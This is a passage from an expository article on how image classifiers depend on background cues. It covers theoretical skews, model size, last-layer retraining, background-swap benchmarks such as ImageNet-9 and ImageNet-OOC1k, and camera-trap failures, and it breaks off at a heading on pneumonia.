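If the object feature is $+1$ for every cow and $-1$ for every camel, and the background is also $+1$ or $-1$, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background completely, however rare cows on sand are. But real cows vary, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate the classes by the object alone grow with the number of training examples. They suspect, but don't prove, that larger collections contain more odd-looking examples.

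This growth makes the background useful. A classifier could separate all the examples by the object, which requires large weights, of size $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$. Or it could let the background handle the common groups and use the object only for the rare ones. In Waterbirds, the second option would leave 240 images for the bird features to separate instead of 4,795. The weights for that, of size $\lVert w_{\min} \rVert$, are much smaller, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the background. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two sizes a geometric skew. With a background feature of $+1$ or $-1$, they prove that its weight $w_b$ satisfies

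$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert w_{\min} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert}$$

If $r$ is below 1/16, the lower bound puts $w_b$ above 1/2. Changing an image's background changes its score by $2w_b$, which is then more than 1, so a correctly classified image with a score of exactly 1 becomes misclassified. As the groups become more equal in size, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces $w_b$ towards 0.

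The other property, a statistical skew, matters because training stops after a finite time. It affects even the simple cow and camel example, where the object and background are one value each. All examples start with about the same loss, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. That average is 1 for the object feature and $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ for the background, where $p$ is the share of examples on their usual background. With $p = 0.95$, the background weight is 90% as large as the object weight after one step.

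Later steps correct this, but very slowly. The updates shrink as the loss falls, and the influence of the background relative to the object declines only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving that influence means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The proof also shows that the decline is slower for larger $p$. A classifier with weights of 1 and 0.9 would still classify these idealised cows on sand correctly, but the margin would be so small that a slightly unclear cow or a brighter patch of sand would be enough to cause an error.

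To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image in a set, one with the usual artificial background cue and one with the unusual cue. They then duplicated the images with the usual cue until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates leave the geometry unchanged because they add no new points to separate. Networks trained on this larger set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, both for handwritten digits and for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

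The theorems hold for linear classifiers under strict conditions, so they don't predict how much a large network will rely on the water behind a boat. They do show that a classifier can learn to use background cues even when the object is easy to recognise.

### Larger models and rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues found in a 2020 paper that a larger network can recognise objects less well and depend more on the background, even though it can represent more complicated patterns. They trained models of different sizes with a reweighted loss, which divides the loss on each image by its group's share of the training set so that every group counts equally.

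One test trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are the rare group. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in the test set. As the networks grew, their average error fell, but the error on the worst group rose above 60%. A test on Waterbirds used logistic regression on different numbers of random combinations of a fixed network's features. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image.

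The explanation resembles the geometric skew. A small model can't memorise individual images, so with a reweighted loss it has to find a pattern that also works for the rare groups. A large model can use the background for the common groups and memorise the few exceptions. If the object feature is noisy, a model that relied on it would also have to memorise images, and the number would grow with the whole training set. In simulations, replacing the background feature with pure noise stopped larger models from doing worse on rare groups.

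Reweighting has little effect once a model fits every training image, because multiplying some of the losses by a constant hardly changes which solution training approaches. Discarding images from the common groups does change it, because the background then predicts the label in fewer images. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all of them.

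With ordinary, unweighted training, small and large models alike had poor accuracy on the rare groups. Increasing model size mostly undid the benefit of reweighting. The paper's title suggests that size makes the background problem worse in general, but the experiments don't support a claim that broad.

Other studies disagree about whether increasing model size helps or hurts. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), larger pre-trained networks did steadily better on the worst group of Waterbirds, while size made no significant difference on CelebA. For networks trained from scratch, size neither helped nor hurt.

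More recent evidence is less favourable to larger models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 publicly available models trained on images and text. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones gained 2.6% in accuracy on ImageNet on average but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading surroundings. The losses appeared mainly on datasets with more complex biases, which may explain why results differed on a simple dataset like Waterbirds.

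*$A^2$* (2026) reports another disadvantage of size in vision transformers, a type of network that computes how much attention to give each part of an image. Among models trained without labels, the last layer's attention picked out the foreground object better in smaller models than in larger ones. Larger models located the object in earlier layers, and using one of those layers instead of the last recovered some of the difference.

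### Last-layer retraining

A classifier that fails on a boat on a trailer may never have learned what a hull looks like, or it may have learned this but given the water more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the second is often true. The last layer of a typical network computes a weighted sum of the earlier layers' features, like the score $x_o + 4x_b$, so those layers can be good at recognising hulls even when the final answer depends mostly on water.

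They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different links between bird and background, then tested each network on the ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
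| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well on a grey background. Even the one that was given no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water in this training had good features for recognising birds, but a misleading background outweighed them. Some of those features probably came from earlier training on ImageNet, which all three networks shared and which includes many kinds of bird.

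Deep feature reweighting is a method that follows from this result. It keeps every layer of the trained network except the last, which it replaces with a new layer trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for a method that trains the whole network using the group label of every training image. On CelebA, deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

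Replacing the last layer did not always work on the domino images, for which the networks were trained from scratch. A new last layer could recover the information in the bottom half almost perfectly when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when the digit always matched and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. If a network can classify every training image without using a difficult feature, it may not learn that feature well enough for any new last layer to help.

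Retraining the last layer helped less with another known weakness, relying on texture instead of shape. When the two conflict, as in an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, people usually go by the shape, but an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 did so in only 21.4% of cases. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on them raised it to 81.4%, so the features can evidently be part of the problem too.

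Hill and colleagues later varied the balance of the training and held-out images while keeping the size of each set constant. They found that retraining the last layer clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out images were better balanced than the training images. Its worst-group accuracy was also close to that of an ordinary network trained on data with the same balance. Some researchers had reported gains even when both sets had the same imbalance, which suggested that the two-stage procedure itself helped, but those gains came mostly from steps that balanced the groups indirectly, such as giving more weight to images that the first network got wrong.

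A new last layer can only use what the fixed features contain, so the improvement is consistent with the claim that object features are often present but underweighted. But the improvement requires images in which the usual link between object and background is weaker, or a good substitute for them. Hill and colleagues also note that nobody has a substantial theory of why ordinary training learns the object features alongside the background, so it isn't guaranteed to do so in a new task.

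### Whether using context is a defect

People also use backgrounds to identify objects. Stephen Palmer (1975), in *The Effects of Contextual Scenes on the Identification of Objects*, showed people a scene such as a kitchen and then briefly flashed an object. After seeing the kitchen, they identified a loaf of bread more often than after seeing no scene, and a mailbox less often. An unusual background can therefore make an object harder for people to identify, as it can for a classifier shown a boat on tarmac, at least when people only glimpse the object.

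The two-feature model shows why context helps when an object is small or partly hidden. Suppose a boat is so far away that the variance of the object feature rises from 1 to 9. The object feature alone then gives an accuracy of 63.1%, while the best combination with the background gives 97.9%. A classifier that had to ignore the water would be of little use for distant boats, even in a harbour where almost every boat is afloat.

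Making a classifier rely less on the background can therefore lower its average accuracy. Deep feature reweighting lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff in models that answer questions about images. Training them on synthetic examples made them rely less on misleading cues, including kinds absent from that training, but reduced their overall performance.

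Whether the object-only classifier is the better choice depends on where it will be used. The classifier in the derivation, with weights of 1 and 4, beats it when at least 84% of the images have their usual background. In the harbour, where 95% of boats are afloat, the classifier in the derivation would get 94% of them right, compared with 84% for the object-only one. At the motorway toll, where only 10% are afloat, it would get 18% right. A developer who doesn't know the mix in advance, or for whom mistakes on the rare group are especially serious, has good reason to prefer the object-only classifier.

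The case for using context is also weaker than it looks, because the best weight for context, relative to the object, varies from image to image. In a sharp close-up of a boat, where the variance of the object feature is 1/16, the best weights are 16 for the object and 4 for the background, and a misleading background hardly matters. A classifier that kept the weights of 1 and 4 would get only 6.8% of such close-ups right if the link between background and label were reversed. People who get a clear, unhurried look at a boat on a trailer recognise it easily.

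The standard network trained on Waterbirds behaved more like the classifier with fixed weights. It recognised at least 93.7% of either kind of bird against a grey background, so most of the birds were clear enough to identify on their own, but its accuracy on the worst group fell to 73.8% when the background was misleading. Even someone who thinks classifiers should use context can reasonably call that a defect.

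Context can also lead a model to report an object that isn't there. In tests described in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model wrongly reported an object in 61.2% of images that showed only the object's usual background and in 64.8% of images from which the researchers had digitally removed it. The paper acknowledges that context sometimes helps recognition. It can help a classifier interpret an unclear boat, but when the water is empty, "boat" is the wrong answer.

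## How much accuracy current models lose when the background changes

To measure how much a classifier depends on backgrounds, researchers cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto the background of another. They then compare the classifier's accuracy on matching pairs of object and background with its accuracy on mismatched pairs, or background swaps, such as a boat on a motorway.

Researchers need to cut and paste the matching pairs in the same way. A pasted object has hard edges and no shadow, and may have lost part of its outline, so a classifier could get it wrong even if it ignored the background. If researchers compared swaps with untouched photographs, they would count errors caused by the editing as dependence on the background.

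### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

The best-known version of the experiment is ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs in each, and made seven altered versions of every photograph. In the version called Mixed-Same, the object sits on a background from another picture of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a class picked at random, so it gives no clue to the label. The difference in accuracy is the background gap:

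$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Other versions show only the background, only the object on a black background, or the object on a background from one fixed wrong class. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and another trained only on the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
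|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Random guessing among the nine classes would give 11.1% accuracy. Across ten networks, the gap was 6 to 14 percentage points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on only the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or its larger number of images explained the smaller gap, and found no evidence for either.

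Pasting lowered accuracy more than changing the background did. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, and another 6.0 between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Comparing the original photographs directly with Mixed-Rand would have made the background seem responsible for the full 19.9-point loss.

Xiao and colleagues could also find, for 87.5% of the objects, a background that made the network answer with the background's class. They searched for the worst case, so this figure measures for how many objects such a failure is possible rather than how often it happens. They also estimated that the network needs the background to classify about 35% of photographs correctly. They counted a photograph if the network got the original right but failed on the same object in Mixed-Rand, and such a failure could also come from the pasting or from a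 misleading new background.

### ImageNet-OOC1k and its distance scale

ImageNet-9 treats a background as either right or wrong for an object, although a dog is surely less out of place in a wolf's forest than on a coral reef. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built ImageNet-OOC1k, a test with degrees of mismatch. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the holes by inpainting, in which software generates plausible surroundings. A person supervised each picture and repeated the step if the result looked wrong. Of the backgrounds, 558 show nature, 533 show settings such as roads and rooms, and 46 fit neither group.

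The distance scale comes from trained classifiers. The weighted sum in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier uses a separate list of weights for each class. Classes that share many features, such as two kinds of sailing boat, tend to have similar weights. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the weights for two classes, the distance between them is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

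This distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues calculated it for every pair of classes in ten classifiers, put the ten sets of distances on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they ranked the object classes by their distance from the class originally in the picture. On a background that once held a catamaran, a yawl would presumably rank near the top and a terrier far down. The distance depends only on the two classes, so it doesn't reflect what the particular background looks like.

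The main experiment tested 35 publicly available models on 953,862 pictures, made by pasting objects from 918 classes onto each of 260 of the backgrounds, with up to four examples per class. The models included older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, newer ones such as ConvNeXt, many vision transformers and one version of CLIP.

Before mixing objects and backgrounds, the researchers tested each separately. Against plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds, the models recognised objects 12 to 16 percentage points less often than in the original photographs. Imperfect cutouts may account for some of that loss. Shown only the background, six representative models named the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

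About a quarter of the wrong answers on empty backgrounds were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Some of the other wrong answers, such as "seashore" for a stretch of coast, described the picture well.

Accuracy on the mixed pictures fell for all 35 models as the distance grew. The models scored 9 to 19 points lower on the 25 farthest ranks than on the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5. Some objects are harder to recognise wherever they appear, and these apparently turned up more often at large distances. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for this, for the object's size and position, and for the difficulty of each background, the average drop was 9.9 points, which is probably the better estimate of the loss caused by the mismatch itself.

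Eight of the ten classifiers used to build the scale are also among the 35 models tested, so the test could be criticized as circular. But models from unrelated families declined by 13.3 points, nearly as much as those eight, which declined by 15.4. The researchers also built a scale from three networks trained without labels, adding to each a simple last layer trained on ImageNet's classes. The average decline on that scale was 12.0 points.

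On scales based on the meaning of the class names, the position of the classes in a dictionary hierarchy, or how similar the example photographs of two classes look, accuracy fell at first and then rose again at large distances. The paper's title refers to "semantic distance", but accuracy declined steadily only with distances taken from layers trained to tell ImageNet's classes apart.

The averages also don't show how much the results differed between backgrounds. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Strong declines occurred mostly in nature scenes, while increases were more common in man-made settings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a forest or a sea creates firmer expectations than a room, which could contain almost anything, but they did not test this.

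### Objects that the patches identify and the answer misses

A vision transformer divides the picture into small squares called patches and computes a set of features for each. ViT-B/16, the model that Bersch and colleagues examined most closely, uses 196 patches. The model also has a separate summary, which collects information from the patches at every layer, and the last layer turns this summary into the final answer. Researchers can instead apply the last layer to a single patch's features to see which class that patch would give.

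Bersch and colleagues call an error "found-but-lost" if the final answer is wrong even though at least 20 of the 196 patches give the object's exact class. ViT-B/16 made this kind of error on 14.1% of a sample of 75,000 pasted pictures, which was about a third of all its errors. The right class was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases, and it was typically second. The patches and the summary had both been moving towards the object's class until the last layer, where the patches continued and the summary moved away.

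To test whether the object could be recovered, the researchers wrote a rule that swaps the model's first and second choices if their scores are close, the two classes are not too similar, and the patches supporting the second choice form the tighter cluster. An object occupies one place, whereas background cues tend to be spread over the picture. The rule raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 5.7 points, but the researchers had tuned it on the same pictures. When they applied it unchanged to four other transformers, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

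Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining similarly showed that the network had computed more about the object than it used in its answer. But the patches are limited evidence of this, because they exchange information at every layer, so a patch that gives the class "dog" need not contain any dog. In the clearest correct cases, about 142 patches gave the pasted object's class, although the object covers only about 20 patches, or a tenth of the picture. Most of the accuracy lost at larger distances came from pictures in which few patches identified the object.

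### Smaller objects, larger losses

The bounding box of a pasted object in ImageNet-OOC1k fills about a fifth of the picture. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, the labelled object's box fills about half, and the object is usually near the middle. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes. They then pasted the objects at three sizes, in either the centre or the top right corner, onto their own background or one from another class.

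The table gives accuracy for objects in the centre, first on their own background and then on another class's background. Hiera is a vision transformer that was first trained on unlabelled images.

| Model, with its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Object fills 1/16 of the picture | Object fills 9/64 | Object fills 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, 85.9% | 59.6%, then 20.2% | 74.4%, then 50.8% | 79.8%, then 67.4% |
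| ResNet-50, 80.2% | 45.8%, then 11.8% | 62.2%, then 23.4% | 72.4%, then 55.9% |
| Hiera-Base, 84.5% | 49.5%, then 4.6% | 67.6%, then 21.8% | 74.1%, then 47.3% |
| ViT-Base trained with CLIP, then on ImageNet, 81.9% | 44.8%, then 7.2% | 63.7%, then 28.6% | 71.3%, then 46.4% |

A foreign background lowered these models' accuracy by 34 to 45 points when the object was smallest and by 12 to 27 points when it was largest. This is expected under the two-feature model, since shrinking the object makes the object feature noisier. Moving the object to the corner usually had less effect than shrinking it.

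Some backgrounds reduced accuracy much more than others. Fatima and colleagues picked out classes that ConvNeXt-Base could often guess from the scene alone, including canoe, gondola and snorkel. They then put ten easily recognised classes of animal, nearly all dogs, on those backgrounds. When the animals were in the centre at the largest size, ConvNeXt-Base got 83.2% right on their own backgrounds and 45.4% on the new ones. When the animals were in the corner, it got 17.0% right on the new backgrounds.

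These losses are larger than those in ImageNet-OOC1k partly because the baselines differ. Fatima and colleagues measure the drop from accuracy on the object's own background, while Bersch and colleagues measure it from accuracy on backgrounds of similar classes. Fatima and colleagues also pasted the whole rectangle around each object, including a strip of its old surroundings. The strip blends into the object's own background but stands out on a foreign one, so pasting causes some of the loss. A control like Mixed-Same would have separated out that effect.

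Every test of this kind has some trouble with realism. In ImageNet-OOC1k, a pasted lorry can be about as large as a pasted beetle, and either can appear in the sky. Bersch and colleagues measured the contrast in brightness and colour along the edges of 3,000 cutouts and found that it explained almost none of the decline in accuracy. But they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of an object not belonging in a scene from the effect of it looking wrong there, for example because it is lit from the wrong side. The trend across distances is therefore more trustworthy than any single accuracy figure.

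### Photographs of real objects in unusual places

Natural photographs avoid the problems of pasting, but the background is never the only thing that changes between them. This problem affected the seaplanes in FOCUS, and it also affects an earlier collection, ObjectNet. ObjectNet's contributors photographed household objects in different rooms and positions and from different angles, and leading models scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

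Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, drew a box round the object in 18,574 ObjectNet pictures and gave the models only what was inside. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own runs on the full pictures, and 10 to 15 points higher than in the results published with ObjectNet. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Cropping also enlarges the object and removes other objects the model might have named, so only part of the gain can come from removing the background. Even with the crops, the models did much worse than on ImageNet.

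CounterAnimal, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual collection of natural photographs for testing CLIP and similar models. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature-recording app iNaturalist, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model from the original study was more than 5 points less accurate on the photographs with uncommon backgrounds.

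Researchers disagree about how much of that gap comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* repeated the test with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classifying it. This should have closed the gap if the background caused all of it, but for two of the larger models the gaps stayed at about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked different parts of the images and recorded how the models' answers changed. It attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size and confusion between similar species.

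These objections seem sound. Photographers may well stand farther from a polar bear on grass than from one on ice, and *Corner Cases* shows how much apparent size alone can matter. The gap on CounterAnimal is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of the background, and for some models the true effect may be close to zero.

### Models trained on images and text

Some evidence suggests that training on captioned pictures makes a model less dependent on background cues. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether versions of CLIP could tell real examples of a class from pictures that contained only a misleading cue. CLIP did this better than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. CLIP was weaker in other ways, for example when a picture had writing in it or a class name had two meanings, like "crane". In ImageNet-OOC1k, CLIP was also among the models that least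 often guessed the missing object from the background alone.

CLIP's advantage has limits. In ImageNet-OOC1k, its accuracy declined with distance much as the other models' did. In *Corner Cases*, the transformer that started from CLIP did about as badly on foreign backgrounds as models trained without captions. Its later training on ImageNet may have undone some of the benefit, but Fatima and colleagues did not test it without that training.

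Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, give two examples of why deleting the background would be a poor remedy. CLIP labelled a close crop of a car "plug", with 46% confidence, but recognised the car in the full picture. The reverse happened with an apple, which CLIP labelled correctly in the crop, with 99% confidence, but called a "tennis ball" in the full picture.

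Janouskova and colleagues also tested SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Classifying only the cropped object raised accuracy for both types of model on unusual backgrounds and lowered it on ordinary ones. Their method runs the classifier on both the crop and the full picture, weights each answer by how clearly a detector has found an object, and keeps the more confident one. In a wide range of tests, it did nearly as well as whichever was better, the crop alone or the full picture alone. That would be hard to achieve if the classifier usually failed on the same pictures with and without cropping.

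CLIP and SigLIP2 choose from a list of labels. *Partition-Aware Unlearning* reports a high rate of invented objects in multimodal models that write their answers as text, which suggests that they have trouble with backgrounds too. But that experiment counted objects reported in empty scenes, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lose on objects that are present.

### Whether more accurate models lose less

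On ImageNet-9, more accurate models lost less accuracy when the background changed. Of the five networks trained on the nine classes, the weakest classified 86.7% of the original photographs correctly and had a background gap of 22.0 points, while the strongest classified 97.6% correctly and had a gap of 13.0 points. The strongest was also better at identifying the class from the background alone, at 45.7% against 41.5% for the weakest. It had learned more about both the object and the background, and its classifications more often matched the object when the two disagreed.

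The results in *Corner Cases* are less encouraging. Hiera-Base is 4 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet, but it was less accurate on foreign backgrounds at all three object sizes and in both positions. Fatima and colleagues also compared two ResNet-50s, one trained on heavily altered pictures, with parts erased or two images blended together. That training raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered it from 46.6% to 36.4% for the largest objects in the corner of a foreign background.

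A much broader study found that ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on an in-distribution test set, is often an excellent guide to accuracy after a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on ordinary and shifted data. For many shifts, the results fell close to a straight line:

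$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under shift}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the function $\Phi$ from the two-feature model. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. If $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with an ordinary accuracy of 84.1% would score 69.1% after the shift, and one with 97.7% would score 93.3%. The first model would lose 15.0 points and the more accurate one 4.4.

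The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy of ImageNet's test set. This is weak evidence about backgrounds, because the people who made the copy tried to reproduce the original mix of pictures. Wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations are a more relevant test, because the background, angle and light all change. On these photographs, the line explained 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet and 54% among models trained from scratch.

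Ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on slides of breast tissue from an unfamiliar hospital. Models with an ordinary accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on these slides. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data and irrelevant features can together be enough to make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift.

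Even when the line fits well, it describes average accuracy over the whole shifted test set. For example, suppose one invented classifier for the toll correctly classifies 90% of boats on water and 60% of boats on trailers, while another correctly classifies 98% and 40%. In a test set where 95% of boats are afloat, their accuracies are 88.5% and 95.1%. In a shifted test set where 80% are afloat, they are 84.0% and 86.4%. The second classifier is more accurate on both test sets, even though it is 20 points less accurate for boats on trailers.

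Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for this pattern in real data. They recorded which shifted images each of hundreds or thousands of models classified correctly, then searched for subsets of those images on which accuracy correlated most negatively with ordinary accuracy. In photographs from a wildlife camera at a new location, the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 images and −0.77 over a subset of about 1,000. In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over a subset containing more than three quarters of them.

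Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to choose the subset and another to measure the correlation, to reduce the risk of finding a chance pattern among so many images. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not just collections of hard images. The size of the selected subsets varied widely between datasets. In one collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the shifted images.

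The search can't identify the cause. Salaudeen and colleagues treat large subsets of this kind as evidence of spurious correlations, but the cue need not be in the background. In the wildlife pictures, the selected animals were more often partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The researchers asked other models to describe what set the subsets apart, and the descriptions were inconsistent.

Models such as CLIP, used without further training, did not show the reversal. Those with higher ordinary accuracy were still more accurate on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this does not prove robustness. The models had not trained specifically on either set of images, so neither was "ordinary" for them. Alternatively, they may have already seen both, since many of the datasets are public.

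Without other information, it is still sensible to choose the model with the highest ordinary accuracy, because such models usually also do better on a shifted test set as a whole. But most boats at the toll are on trailers, and for a single group like that, higher ordinary accuracy may predict better results only weakly, or may even predict worse ones. Testing two classifiers on a modest set of trailer pictures would be a better way to choose between them than relying on a few points of difference on ImageNet.

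## Failures in the field, from camera traps to hospitals

Background cues also cause errors outside laboratory datasets, in wildlife camera pictures, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. In most published cases, researchers trained a classifier themselves and tested it at a new site. In a few, they tested a product already on sale. There appears to be no well-documented case of the background causing a product to fail in routine use.

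### Camera traps

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one spot, where heat or movement triggers it. Since it never moves, nearly all its pictures have the same background. The mix of animals also differs from one camera to the next, so the background can be a strong clue to the label. Suppose each of ten cameras has one species that makes up 70% of its pictures. A classifier could learn to recognise each camera by a rock or a fence post, answer with that camera's most common species, and be right 70% of the time without using the animal at all. Those landmarks would not help it identify animals at an eleventh camera with a different background.

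Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect with 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations. They repeated the experiment with every picture cropped to the animal. The table leaves out pictures with no animal.

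| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping cut the gap in error rate between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background caused much of it. But the relative increase in errors at new locations was larger with cropping (140%) than without (115%). Cropping also makes the animal larger in the image, so it would probably have reduced errors everywhere even if the network had ignored the background.

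Beery and colleagues thought the mix of species was probably not the cause, because all the locations were in one region with the same species and the overall mix was similar in the two test sets. They could not rule out the equipment, because some cameras used infrared and others a white flash, and lighting and camera angle also varied. Some mistakes at new locations had little to do with scenery. Even in cropped pictures, the network mistook one bobcat for a domestic cat and another, in an unfamiliar pose, for a raccoon.

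The paper also opens with an often-cited demonstration involving cows on a beach. The researchers submitted three photographs to ClarifAI, a commercial image-labeling service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another they included "mammal" but not "cow". Outsiders were testing a marketed product, but they used only three photographs, which illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs. The photographs also differ in more than the background.

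The WILDS collection turned the camera-trap problem into a standard benchmark. Its wildlife part contains about 203,000 pictures from 323 cameras and tests classifiers on cameras not used in training. With ordinary training, average accuracy fell only from 75.7% at familiar cameras to 71.6% at new ones, but the macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0. This score combines precision with the share of a species' pictures that the classifier finds, and it gives every species equal weight. Performance evidently fell most on the rarer species, which barely affect average accuracy.

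Camera-trap pictures remain a standard example of distribution shift, according to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), and classifiers are more accurate on cropped animals than on whole pictures. In the usual procedure, described in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a program called MegaDetector first finds the animals and discards empty pictures, and a second program names the species. Moving to new locations hurts detection much less than species identification. When Beery and colleagues tested detectors on single pictures, a standard detection score fell from about 77% to about 71% at new locations. The difference almost disappeared when the detectors could use the most confident result from a short burst of pictures.

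Species recognition can be unreliable at some cameras even when the pictures are cropped to the animals. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on pictures and text about living things, at 546 camera traps. They cropped the pictures to the animals, with a margin of background, and gave the model a list of the species expected at each camera. Accuracy, with every species counted equally, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at another 162.

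Jeon and colleagues argue that many ecologists need a classifier that keeps working at one location for years, which a benchmark of new locations doesn't test. Even a fixed camera's background changes as plants grow and snow falls. Beery and colleagues had found that splitting their pictures into training and test sets at a single date made the test harder, because the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons. They alternated training days and test days instead.

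Retraining a model on pictures from its own camera can make it worse. At 20 of the cameras, BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% without retraining. After simple retraining on all the labelled pictures up to a given date, it averaged 53.2% on pictures from the following period. A more careful procedure, which changed fewer of the model's weights and gave more importance to rare species, raised the average to 82.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the failure of simple retraining to scarce, unbalanced examples and to changes in both the animals and the backgrounds, so the drop doesn't measure background dependence alone.

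These are all tests of models that researchers ran themselves. *Standing on Open Shoulders* also describes an evaluation of existing camera-trap platforms on their users' own pictures. The platforms generally found a low to moderate share of each species' pictures, and most users would still need to check the predictions, according to the evaluation. This is closer to evidence about products in service, but it doesn't separate mistakes caused by the background from those with other causes, such as a species being rare in the training data.

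### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

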